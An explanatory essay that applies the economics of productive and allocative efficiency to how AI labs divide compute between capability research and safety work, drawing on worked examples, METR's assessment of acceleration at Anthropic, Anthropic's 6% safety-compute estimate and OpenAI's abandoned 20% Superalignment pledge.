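# Productive and Allocative Efficiency in AI Development: Fast Capability Gains and the Mix of Safety Work

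## What do productive and allocative efficiency mean?

Economists use productive and allocative efficiency to judge how well people use limited resources. A producer is productively efficient when it wastes nothing, meaning that with its current inputs and methods it could not make more of one thing without making less of another. A factory can meet this standard and still make the wrong goods. A society is allocatively efficient when it produces the mix of goods that is best for its members, out of all the mixes it could produce without waste.

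AI labs, the companies that build advanced AI models, improve their models quickly and devote a small part of their resources to making them safe. This doesn't establish that they are productively efficient (very good at their work) or allocatively inefficient (doing too much of one kind of work), though an economist might describe them that way. Fast progress can come from a huge budget as well as from thrift, and a small share for safety is too small only if society would be better off with a larger one.

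### The production frontier

OpenStax's *The Production Possibilities Frontier and Social Choices*, part of an introductory textbook, uses the example of a society that makes only healthcare and education. On a graph with education on the horizontal axis and healthcare on the vertical one, the combinations the society can produce by using all its resources without waste form a downward-sloping curve called the production frontier. The society can't reach points beyond the frontier, and points inside it are wasteful because the society could have more of both goods. Every point on the frontier is productively efficient, even at the ends, where nobody goes to school or nobody sees a doctor.

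The curve bulges outward because the opportunity cost of each further unit of a good, meaning what society gives up to get it, rises as society makes more of that good. At the end where all the money goes to healthcare, children see a doctor every day whether they are ill or not, and there are no schools. Moving a little money into education there adds a great deal of schooling and barely harms health. At the opposite end, the last few doctors retrain as science teachers, which barely improves the schools and badly harms health. Marginal cost is the cost of one more unit, and marginal benefit is what one more unit is worth to those who get it.

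A frontier holds only for given inputs and methods. More inputs or better methods push it outward, so a society can have more of everything without becoming less wasteful. The same is true of a company. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion in 2026 on compute (the processing capacity used to train, test and run AI models), roughly triple its 2025 budget according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. This spending moves OpenAI's frontier outward whether or not the company uses the new chips well.

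Every point on the curve is productively efficient, so choosing the best one requires a second standard, allocative efficiency. OpenStax defines the allocatively efficient point as the combination that society "most desires", and concedes that finding out what a society desires can be controversial. Economists make the idea precise with a social welfare function, a rule that ranks outcomes for a whole society by combining the interests of its members. They then imagine a social planner who chooses the allocation that ranks highest, which gives them a best mix to compare with real ones. People have long disputed which rule the planner should follow and whether any rule is adequate, but the definition of allocative efficiency needs one.

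### Farrell on waste, Samuelson on public goods

Measuring productive efficiency became a field after the Cambridge economist Michael Farrell published "The Measurement of Productive Efficiency" in 1957. In *The Tale of Two Research Communities*, Førsund and Sarafoglou (2003) stress his starting assumption that producers may operate inefficiently. Earlier statistical work had mostly described average performance, whereas Farrell compared each producer with a frontier. For practical purposes, he recommended drawing that frontier from the best observed practice.

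His measure of technical efficiency divides the inputs that best practice would need to produce a given output by the inputs the producer actually used. A farm that uses 100 units of inputs where the best farms would need 80 scores 0.8. A second ratio, which he called price efficiency and later writers call allocative efficiency, measures how close the producer's mix of inputs comes to the cheapest one at current prices. The same farm might score 0.9 on this measure if it has too many tractors and too few workers, and so would still spend too much after cutting out all waste. Multiplying the two ratios gives an overall efficiency of 0.72, which means that the farm could have produced the same output for 28% less money.

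"Allocative efficiency" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. Grifell-Tatjé and Lovell (2004), in *Farrell's technical efficiency measurement*, describe Farrell's version as avoiding the misallocation of resources in light of their relative prices, meaning the prices of inputs. It takes the output as given, so a lab could get a perfect score while producing far too little safety. A lab would score badly if it hired too many engineers and rented too few chips. For a lab with a fixed budget, this mistake is a kind of waste, since the lab ends up with less of everything than its money could have bought. The textbook meaning, the right mix of outputs for society, is the one that matters for the balance between safety and capability.

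Paul Samuelson's 1954 paper "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure" helps explain why a producer's mix may differ from society's best mix. Samuelson traced the theory to Italian, Austrian and Scandinavian writers of the previous 75 years. It concerns goods for which one person's consumption "leads to no subtractions from any other individual's consumption", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*. Sally can still listen to a Bruckner symphony after Bob has heard it, but she cannot eat a grain of rice that he has eaten. A few years later Richard Musgrave added a separate criterion, whether anyone can keep others from benefiting. Economists now usually call a good public when many people can use it at once and nobody can easily shut them out.

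Scientific ideas are generally public goods unless a patent protects them, and so is published safety knowledge. Once a lab publishes a method for catching a model that deceives its users, every other lab can apply it without using it up. A method that the lab keeps secret benefits only that lab and is not a public good unless it leaks.

An ordinary good is worth making if its buyer would pay more than it costs. Everyone enjoys the same unit of a public good, so it is worth making if its total value to all of them exceeds its cost. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a radio station costs 150 and is worth 100 each to Bob and Sally. Together they value it at 200, so it should be built. But if Bob pays for it alone, he loses 50, while Sally listens for free and gains 100. Sally would also lose 50 by paying alone, and if both wait for the other to pay, the station is not built.

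An external cost is harm from a decision that falls on people other than the decision-maker. The usual example is factory smoke. If a lab releases a model that helps criminals break into a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients bear much of the damage. With external costs, as with public goods, the decision-maker considers only some of the decision's effects.

### What a lab does with its compute

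A lab divides its compute between capability research, safety work and serving customers. Capability research is meant to make models able to do more. Besides the training run that produces a finished model, it includes experiments at various scales, the generation of synthetic data, and the training of models that the company never releases, all of which Denain and Wu (2026) list in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. Safety work covers alignment research, which is meant to make a model pursue the goals its developers and users intend; evaluation, which tests a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before and after release; and incident response, which means detecting, containing, investigating and reporting harmful events that involve a model. Serving customers means running finished models to answer their requests. The same chips can do most of these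 jobs, so using them for one leaves less compute for the others. This makes compute a convenient unit for describing the trade-off. Anthropic's September 2026 page, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, includes compute allocation as one of three measures meant to help the public follow what labs do. But compute is an incomplete unit because safety work also takes people's time, and investigating an incident may take a lot of that time and very little compute.

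### The condition for the best mix

Setting customers aside, we can treat capability and safety as two products that a lab makes from a fixed stock of compute. At any point on its frontier, the lab must give up some capability to produce one more unit of safety. The mix is best where that amount equals the amount of capability society would be willing to give up for the unit, according to its social welfare function.

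To see why, take a mix where they differ. Say that another unit of safety would cost one unit of capability, and society would gladly give up three. Moving some compute into safety then makes society better off, and so does moving a bit more. Each further unit of safety costs more capability than the last, however, because the frontier bulges outward, and at some point the cost catches up with what society would pay. Beyond that point the lab is overspending on safety and should move compute back. (The rule has an exception at the ends of the curve. If even the very first unit of safety cost more than society would give for it, the best amount would be none.)

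A well-run lab follows the same procedure but uses its own valuation instead of society's. It moves along its frontier until one more unit of safety would require giving up exactly as much capability as the lab is willing to give up for it. The lab is productively efficient because it has wasted nothing, but its mix is best for society only if it values safety, relative to capability, as society does. Productive efficiency does not require this, because its definition does not refer to anyone's preferences.

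### A worked example

All the numbers here are invented. A lab has 100 units of compute. It puts *x* units into capability and *s* units into safety, and gets

C = 10√x and S = 10√s, with x + s = 100.

The square roots give diminishing returns, so four times the compute gives twice the output. Squaring both outputs and adding them gives C² + S² = 10,000, so the frontier is a quarter of a circle with radius 100. At any point on it, one more unit of safety requires giving up S/C units of capability, which equals √(s/x).

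The lab values its output at C + 0.25S, so it would give up a quarter of a unit of capability for a unit of safety. It chooses the mix where √(s/x) = 0.25, which makes s one sixteenth of x, or about 6 of the 100 units of compute. Society's welfare function is C + 0.5S, so its best mix has √(s/x) = 0.5, which makes s a quarter of x, or 20 units. The table also includes a lab that wastes a fifth of its compute but splits the remaining 80 units in the proportion that is best for society.

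| | Compute for capability | Compute for safety | C | S | Value to the lab | Value to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab's own choice | 94.1 | 5.9 | 97.0 | 24.3 | 103.1 | 109.1 |
| Best mix for society | 80 | 20 | 89.4 | 44.7 | 100.6 | 111.8 |
| A fifth wasted, right split | 64 | 16 | 80 | 40 | 90 | 100 |

The figure of 6 follows from the weight of 0.25, which nobody has measured. It only coincidentally matches Anthropic's estimate, reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), that safety work took about 6% of its research and development compute in one week of July 2026.

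The lab wastes nothing at the mix it chooses, but it could produce one more unit of safety there by giving up 0.25 units of capability, and society would be willing to give up 0.5. One way to read the gap is as an external effect, in which the lab counts a quarter of a unit of value for each unit of safety and ignores another quarter that goes to outsiders. In that case, if the lab moved to the best mix, outsiders would gain about 5.1 and the lab would lose about 2.5, for a net gain of 2.7. The lab will therefore resist the move unless someone compensates or compels it. Persuading a wasteful lab to end its waste is much easier, because it could then have more capability and more safety.

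The wasteful lab also does worse by society's measure. It scores 100, which is 11.8 below the best possible score, while the well-run lab with the wrong mix falls short by only 2.7, even though it puts less than a third of the right amount of compute into safety. Close to the best mix, moving compute to safety loses society nearly as much in capability as it gains in safety, so even a fairly large error in the split lowers the score only slightly. Waste lowers the score more because it reduces both products, with no gain in either to offset the loss.

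That ranking depends on how much society values safety. If a unit of safety were worth as much to society as a unit of capability, the best split would be even and would score 141.4. The lab's 6 units would score 121.3, while a lab that wasted a fifth of its compute and divided the rest evenly would score 126.5, so the wrong mix would now be the larger failure. With these formulas, the lab's mix does more damage than wasting a fifth of the compute if society would give up more than about 0.86 units of capability for a unit of safety, and less damage below that figure.

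## Does fast capability progress show that a lab is productively efficient?

Fast progress does not by itself show that a lab is productively efficient, because a lab's models can improve in several ways. More compute, more staff or better research methods push the lab's production frontier outward. Cutting waste brings the lab closer to the frontier, and moving resources from safety to capability shifts it along the frontier towards the capability end. Of these changes, only cutting waste improves productive efficiency, which depends only on how close the lab is to its frontier.

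The wasteful lab from the worked example loses a fifth of its 100 units of compute. Each change in the table below raises its capability from 80 to 89.4. The last column gives its technical efficiency by Farrell's measure.

| | Total compute | Wasted | Capability | Safety | Technical efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 20 | 80 | 40 | 0.8 |
| More compute | 125 | 25 | 89.4 | 44.7 | 0.8 |
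| Better methods (12% more output from the same compute) | 100 | 20 | 89.4 | 44.7 | 0.8 |
| No waste | 100 | 0 | 89.4 | 44.7 | 1.0 |
| All safety compute moved to capability | 100 | 20 | 89.4 | 0 | 0.8 |

Someone who sees only the lab's benchmark scores can't tell these changes apart. The lab's compute bill would show whether it had bought more chips, and its internal records would show whether safety work had stopped. Better methods and less waste are harder to tell apart because both give more output from the same compute. They differ in whether the lab already knew how to do better. Inventing a faster training algorithm moves the frontier, whereas getting two teams to share results so that they stop running the same experiments cuts waste.

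### Falling costs and growing budgets

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. To achieve this for one year by cutting waste alone, a lab would need to have been wasting about 92% of its inputs at the start. To achieve it for two years, the lab would need to have been wasting more than 99%. A lab can eliminate a given piece of waste only once, but the production frontier can keep moving, so when costs fall this quickly for years, most of the fall has to come from something other than cutting waste.

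The cost of training a model has fallen quickly too. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) name two main causes, cheaper hardware and better algorithms. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021, a nearly fourfold fall each year. The paper cites one estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and another that the compute needed for a given accuracy in image classification halves every nine months. Together, these rates give a 3.6-fold fall in cost each year. The estimates come from separate studies and match the observed fall only roughly, but they leave little of it for waste reduction to explain.

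Pilz and colleagues call the combined effect "compute efficiency", which differs from productive efficiency. Cheaper hardware is mostly the chipmakers' achievement, and it helps a badly run lab as much as a well-run one.

It is hard to say how much of the rest comes from better methods. Epoch AI warns that estimates of software progress could change by close to a factor of ten if some of their statistical assumptions were relaxed. Much of that progress may come from better data instead of new algorithms. Some of the most important methods also help mainly in large training runs, so a lab that buys more chips may appear to have improved its methods as well.

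Budgets have grown. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) attributes much of AI progress so far to growth in compute, and says the largest labs are planning infrastructure that costs tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than their profits. Epoch AI also finds that OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute has been growing faster than the world's total.

A lab that grows this fast can become more wasteful and still speed up. Suppose the lab in the table doubles its compute to 200 units, but the share it wastes rises from a fifth to two fifths. Its useful compute rises from 80 units to 120. If it divides those units in the same proportions as before, its capability rises by 22% while its technical efficiency falls from 0.8 to 0.6.

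### What sped up Anthropic?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence of acceleration at a single lab. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked inside the company for eleven weeks. It estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could accelerate other developers.

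The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the score has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. So some acceleration is likely, but its size is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers and may not carry over to more complex work.

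In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist thinks Anthropic may have been catching up. The blogger points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, while Anthropic's models showed no such jump until late 2025. Each company seems to have sped up once, by about the same factor, and Anthropic may just have got the benefits of large-scale reasoning training later.

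Anthropic's speed-up looks most like a gain in productive efficiency if it came from adopting what OpenAI already did. A lab that adopts a rival's methods moves closer to best observed practice, which Farrell used as the frontier. But the speed-up would then mainly show that Anthropic had been behind. And if OpenAI had kept the important details secret, Anthropic was not wasting anything by failing to use them, because they were not yet part of its own methods.

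How much progress sped up in the reasoning era also depends on the test. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three of four measures. The exception was an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, possibly because developers had not focused their recent training on this kind of task. Part of a lab's measured speed can therefore come from shifting effort from other capabilities to those that popular benchmarks test.

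Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in October 2026. A lab that wastes nothing will still make only steady progress if its inputs grow and its methods improve at a steady rate, so the lack of a speed-up is not a sign of waste.

### AI help or extra compute?

METR is confident that growth in training compute does not explain Anthropic's acceleration. It tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, but that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. A well-known jump in late 2025 and the following spring is consistent with other factors playing a large role. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, quotes Anthropic as crediting the gains it could identify to human research, and suggests that more training compute was probably also a factor.

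Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks the 80% figure gives AI too much credit. Researchers need compute for experiments as well as for training finished models, and when AI helps them produce more ideas, a lab has a reason to buy more compute to test them. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit:

software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

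Labour here includes work by both people and AI. Suppose AI doubles the amount of labour. With the same compute, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or 1.46. An extra unit of compute also becomes 1.46 times as useful, since there are more ideas to test. If the lab can get compute at a constant price, it will keep adding compute until an extra unit is again worth only its price. Under this formula, that happens when compute has also doubled. The added compute speeds up progress by a further factor of 2^0.45, or 1.37, so progress is twice as fast overall.

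On a logarithmic scale, which turns multiplication into addition, labour contributes 55% of that doubling and compute contributes 45%. Dividing METR's 80% in the same proportions attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to research compute, leaving 20% for other causes. Tadepalli concludes that AI's direct share is below half. But if the extra compute was worth buying only because AI had arrived, METR could reasonably credit AI with both parts, and some of the disagreement is then about how to assign credit.

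The price of compute matters more. A lab gets extra research compute by buying chips or by diverting them from other uses, such as serving customers, and the cost of doing so may rise. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, reports that for AI to account for 80% of the combined effect, the cost of another unit of compute would have to rise about 2.5 times with every doubling of compute. If the cost stayed constant, an 80% share would require Anthropic to have made less than a third of the best adjustment to its compute after a full year. Tadepalli finds that hard to believe, given how important compute decisions are to the company.

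So the calculation assumes that Anthropic chooses its mix of inputs well, which Farrell calls price efficiency. If the price of compute is constant, a larger role for AI means that the lab responded badly to its researchers' new speed. The resulting split can't be evidence that Anthropic is efficient, because Tadepalli assumed price efficiency to derive it.

The dispute also affects estimates of how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats capability as training compute multiplied by the quality of a lab's methods. If better methods alone double the pace of progress, they must be improving more than twice as fast as before, because training compute is still growing at its old rate. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, puts the factor at 2 to 3 after allowing for uncertainty. She then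 assumes that labour and experiment compute are about equally important. If experiment compute grows no faster than before, labour must speed up by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings her estimate to about 10.

If experiment compute grew in proportion to labour, as Tadepalli expects, the factor would not need to be squared. A labour speed-up of 2 to 3 would be enough, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

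Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, with a fourfold speed-up, the company would be just as happy if its technical staff had no AI help but worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. The post calls this very unlikely for the models Anthropic had then. Cotra's tenfold figure comes from a later assessment, and she notes that Anthropic's staff have informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times.

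Neither account attributes the acceleration to less waste. AI assistance gives a lab more labour or better methods, and new chips give it more inputs. If the lab took some of the research compute from safety work, it also moved along its frontier. Anthropic's estimate of safety's share of compute covers only one week of July 2026, so it can't show whether that happened.

### Are failed experiments waste?

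The economist William Janeway objects to judging innovative organisations by their efficiency. In Project Syndicate's *False Economies*, he argues that science and technology progress through trial and error, with far more failures than successes. He calls the dead-end research and failed companies that are part of this process "Schumpeterian waste", after Joseph Schumpeter, the economist who studied how new products and firms destroy old ones. All of this waste is a loss under a standard that compares how resources are used today with their best use today.

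His examples include Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that put $11 billion into Covid-19 vaccines in 2020. It funded six vaccine programmes at once, and regulators authorised the first vaccines by the end of the year. Nobody knew in advance which candidates would work, so funding six looks extravagant only in hindsight. Janeway makes a similar case about the Second World War, when American manufacturing productivity fell while the country produced enough to win.

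I think the objection works against a crude measure of efficiency but not against the concept itself. Suppose a lab has ten ideas and knows that exactly one will work, but can't tell which. Testing them in random order takes 5.5 tests on average, of which 4.5 fail. Those failures aren't waste, because the lab could not have expected to find the good idea in fewer tests with what it knew. Now suppose the lab already has results that rule out five of the ideas, but the testers never look at them. Using those results would have cut the average to three tests, so an average of 2.5 tests are wasted.

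 An outsider who counts failures would see no difference in kind between the two labs.

Cheap AI labour makes it harder to tell whether fast progress reflects productive efficiency. Barlark quotes an Anthropic researcher as saying that people can now "spam 10 ideas" and see which work. Progress could speed up whether this is the best way to search when ideas take almost no effort to code, or whether it wastes compute on ideas that a little thought would have ruled out.

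Janeway also argues that efficiency can reduce resilience. Companies that kept minimal stocks looked efficient until the pandemic disrupted their supply chains. Spare capacity is worth paying for when conditions may change, but efficiency measured in a quiet year won't reflect its value. A lab's incident response team could similarly look idle in a year with few incidents.

### Efficient at capability, wasteful at safety

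A lab can run its capability research efficiently and still waste much of its safety spending. Such a lab is not productively efficient as a whole, because it could produce more safety without giving up any capability, but its benchmark scores would not show this waste.

Suppose the well-run lab in the worked example uses half of its safety compute for measures that reassure people without reducing risk. Capability stays at 97.0, while safety falls from 24.3 to 17.1. If a unit of safety is worth half a unit of capability to society, society loses the equivalent of about 3.6 units of capability to this waste, more than the 2.7 it was already losing because the safety budget was too small.

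Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* examines when such waste is likely. It models a developer that will sacrifice only a limited amount of an AI system's usefulness for safety. For example, the developer might accept a measure that slows all its work by 20%. People who want more safety can develop techniques that provide more safety for each unit of usefulness lost, which pushes the frontier outward, or persuade the developer to sacrifice more usefulness, which moves the developer along the frontier.

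The model assumes that the developer picks the measures that reduce risk most for the resources they use. Redwood Research finds this plausible in two situations. A developer may share the safety advocates' beliefs and values but be in a hurry, perhaps because a competitor is close behind. Or it may care less about the risks but agree to a limited set of concessions and let well-informed people choose them. Employees could bargain for such concessions by threatening to quit, and they would have good reason to ask for the most effective measures.

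The assumption fails when the developer tries to satisfy people who judge safety differently. If its staff are angry about a minor risk, the cheapest way to calm them may do little about a major one. Outside assessors have to focus on claims they can justify to their audience, and regulators have to choose in advance measures that someone can verify. The developer then has no general safety budget that it spends on whatever works best. Pushing it to spend more may produce what the post calls "safety theater".

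A legal limit on the total risk a company may impose would avoid some of this, because the company could look for the most efficient way to meet it. Redwood Research doubts that governments will adopt a meaningful limit, since it expects companies to impose risks that regulators would find insane if they believed the numbers. It expects both efficient and inefficient choices as dangerous AI develops, and suggests the inefficient ones may matter more. The post's argument is about incentives and includes no measurements, so it is a reason to look for waste in safety work but not an estimate of how much there is.

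### What happens when productivity doubles?

Better methods can also change which mix is best. The table shows the worked example with productivity doubled in capability (10√x becomes 20√x), in safety (10√s becomes 20√s), or in both. The lab's own valuation of safety stays the same throughout.

| Productivity | Worth of a unit of safety to society | Lab's safety share of compute | Best safety share of compute | Society's loss from the lab's mix |
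|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.5 | 5.9% | 20% | 2.7 |
| Both double | 0.5 | 5.9% | 20% | 5.3 |
| Only capability doubles | 0.5 | 1.5% | 5.9% | 1.5 |
| Only capability doubles, and safety is worth more | 1 | 1.5% | 20% | 12.7 |

If both productivities double, the lab's preferred split stays the same, and so does the split that is best for society. Every output doubles, and so does the loss from the wrong mix, which therefore remains 2.4% of the best possible score. A lab can thus become much more productive, without wasting anything, while the loss from its choice of mix grows each year.

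The result is very different if only capability research becomes more productive. Moving a unit of compute into safety then means giving up twice as much capability as before, and society's best safety share falls from 20% to about 6%. This case may be realistic if AI helps most with tasks that have clear answers and safety research has fewer such tasks. It seems to justify a small safety share, and even implies that society should want less safety in absolute terms than before.

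That conclusion depends on the value of a unit of safety staying the same as models become more capable. Safety work is worth more when a model can break into a hospital's computers than when it can only write a clumsy phishing email. If the value of a unit of safety doubles along with capability productivity, the best safety share stays at 20%. The lab still uses its old valuation, so it cuts its safety share to 1.5%, and the loss to society rises to 12.7.

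Redwood Research argues that if each further gain in capability matters less to a developer than the last, making the developer more capable will lead it to spend more on safety. The example instead assumes that every unit of capability has the same value. If later units were worth less, the best safety share would fall by less than the table shows, and it could rise.

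## How much of a lab's compute and research goes to safety?

Labs publish very little about how they divide their resources. The most direct figure comes from Anthropic, which estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research and development compute between July 13 and 20, 2026. It published the estimate that September, along with measurements of how much of its research AI does and how closely it oversees its AI agents. A few days earlier, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by its chief executive (Amodei, 2026), had called for slower progress in AI capabilities. Anthropic expects its numbers to shift if AI developers coordinate on a slowdown, so the 6% applies to a lab working without such an agreement.

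Anthropic chose to track compute partly because outsiders may be able to check it. The company called compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, as quoted in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026).

Sources disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. Park (2026), in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a summary on a Korean programmers' forum, gives it as safety's share of the compute used in AI-led research. If so, safety's share of AI-led research at Anthropic is twice its share of the company's research overall. But EconoTimes reports that AI-driven research used 12% of all research compute, in which case the figure doesn't measure safety's share at all. EconoTimes also mentions that Anthropic discussed limiting the share of compute available to AI research agents. This slightly favours the EconoTimes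 reading, since anyone setting such a limit would want to know the agents' current share.

The 6% figure is also limited because it covers only one week, and a lab's use of research compute rises sharply during a large training run. Suppose safety work uses 6 units of compute every week and capability research uses 94, including 40 for a training run. When the run ends and those 40 units switch to serving customers, safety's share of research compute rises from 6% to 10%, even though the safety teams are doing the same work as before.

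Anthropic's way of classifying the work also lowers the figure. It counted mixed-purpose work as capability research and left out safeguard classifiers, models that check customers' requests and the replies to them for misuse. If a tenth of what it counted as capability research also served safety, counting that tenth as safety research would have put the safety share at about 15%.

The 6% also leaves out people's time. If one in five of a lab's researchers worked on safety, but each used a quarter as much compute as a colleague in capability research, safety would take 20% of the research staff and 5.9% of the research compute. The 6% is therefore hard to compare with Amodei's statement that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction of our efforts" to AI risks. He includes informing the public and advocating regulation, which need hardly any compute.

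### One lab, five safety shares

The share of compute that goes to safety can depend as much on the total it is measured against as on what counts as safety. Dean and Larsen (2026), who work with the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, give an invented example of a lab's disclosure in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. In their example, capability research takes 64% of all the lab's compute, non-capability research 4%, serving customers 21% (including 2% where the results feed back into training), and safeguard classifiers 4%. The remaining 7% sits idle.

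The table works out several safety shares for this one lab.

| What counts as safety | Total | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Non-capability research | All compute | 4% |
| Non-capability research | All compute except idle chips | 4.3% |
| Non-capability research | Research compute | 5.9% |
| Non-capability research and safeguard classifiers | All compute | 8% |
| Non-capability research and safeguard classifiers | Research compute and safeguard classifiers | 11.1% |

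A lab that reported 4% could be making the same choice as Anthropic with its 6%, though a reader might conclude that Anthropic was 50% more generous. A lab that reports safety research's share of all its compute will also see the figure fall whenever it wins more customers, even if it gives safety research the same priority as before.

Non-capability research is also only an approximation of safety work. It leaves out safety research that makes models more capable as a side effect, and it could include projects unrelated to safety.

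### Safety in the accounts

Total spending would be a better measure than total compute in one respect, because it covers people as well as chips. Epoch AI has broken down the spending of Anthropic and two Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
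| Research compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Compute for serving customers | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | Included in "other" | 15% | 23% |
| Other | 30% | 27% | 15% |

The Chinese figures come from documents the two companies published when they went public in January 2026. For Anthropic, Epoch AI used news reports of the company's own projections, and it calls the results somewhat speculative. It treated the reported $4.1 billion cost of training models as research compute and inferred the cost of serving customers from the company's reported profit margin.

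None of the three breakdowns lists safety separately. Safety researchers' salaries are included in staff costs, and the chips they use in research compute.

Applying Anthropic's July 2026 share of 6% to its 2025 budget of $4.1 billion gives a rough estimate of $250 million, or 2.5% of the company's expenses in 2025. This mixes two years and assumes that an hour of compute costs the same whoever uses it. It also leaves out salaries, which could easily be a large part of the cost of safety work.

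Anthropic has since made the same kind of filing as the Chinese labs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, noted in October that the company had submitted its S-1, the document a company must file before selling shares to the American public. US accounting rules require companies to disclose their total research and development spending but not to break it down by purpose, so investors can learn a lab's research budget without learning what share went to safety.

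### Counting papers

Counting publications is one way to track research without a company's cooperation. At ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences, safety papers rose from 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019 (9 papers) to 8.3% in 2026 (999 papers). The 2026 figures don't yet include NeurIPS.

These figures come from a language model that read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 and sorted them into four classes. Safety has no sharp boundary with neighbouring subjects, such as making models truthful, so different instructions to the model would probably have changed the share in any one year, but they are unlikely to explain a 25-fold rise.

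The count covers a whole research field, and AI labs are a small part of it. Google DeepMind appears on 107 of the safety papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Together that is about a tenth of the total, or less if some papers have authors from more than one of these labs. The method misses some affiliations, but most of the growth has clearly come from outside these labs. Safety's share of conference papers could therefore rise even if its share of research fell at every lab.

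It also covers some parts of safety work much better than others. The largest category, with 657 papers, is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Tests for dangerous capabilities account for only 55 papers, and incident response has no category. A team may spend a month containing a break-in without producing anything it could submit to a conference.

Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index. He used a Gemini model to classify each item as safety or non-safety work from its title, then fitted a curve to each lab's results. The share of work about safety was falling at Anthropic, rising at OpenAI and rising slightly at DeepMind. Finke suggests that someone who judged OpenAI and Anthropic only on their current output might rank them equally.

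That result would surprise most people who follow the two companies, and there are good reasons to doubt it. The samples are small, so the labs' uncertainty ranges overlap or nearly overlap. Every publication counts equally, whether it took a week or a year. One commenter pointed out that Anthropic puts many of its safety posts only on a separate alignment site, which Finke hadn't included, so the decline at Anthropic may partly reflect where the company publishes. DeepMind does a lot of scientific work unrelated to its language models and can publish it freely, which makes safety look like a smaller part of what the lab does.

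Another commenter made the more serious objection that labs publish little of the research that improves their most advanced models. They have commercial reasons to keep it secret and fewer reasons to hide safety work. Suppose a lab completes 10 safety projects and 90 capability projects in a year, and publishes all of the safety projects but only 10 of the others. Safety then makes up half of its publications but only a tenth of its research. If the lab stops publishing capability work, the published safety share rises to 100% without any increase in safety research.

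Finke replied that he expected successful capability results to appear anyway, perhaps six months late. Recent events suggest a longer delay. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published a graph of how Anthropic's pretraining loss has fallen over time. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of its training, and researchers use it to forecast how strong the model will be. A month earlier, OpenAI had published a similar graph with results going back to GPT-3.5, a 2022 model. Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, remarked that labs rarely share such data. If results like these can take four years to appear, a count of publications will miss much of what labs do.

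### OpenAI's 20% promise

In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured to date to a new safety team called Superalignment, a far larger share than Anthropic's 6%. The team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, aimed to find within four years a way to control AI systems much smarter than people.

Less than a year later OpenAI disbanded the team, and Leike resigned the same month. Fortune (2024) reported, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that its compute budget never came close to the promised 20%. Wccftech quotes Leike as saying that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that its research was getting harder to do.

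Later in 2024, OpenAI gave US senators a different account, saying that the promise had always applied to safety work across the company and that OpenAI was still keeping it. The original announcement is hard to read that way, because it introduced the new team and dedicated the compute "to this effort" in the same sentence. Without a breakdown of OpenAI's compute, outsiders can't tell whether it met the broader target.

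According to Quartz, one person said that OpenAI also never made clear whether its promise was for 20% or 5% in each of the four years.

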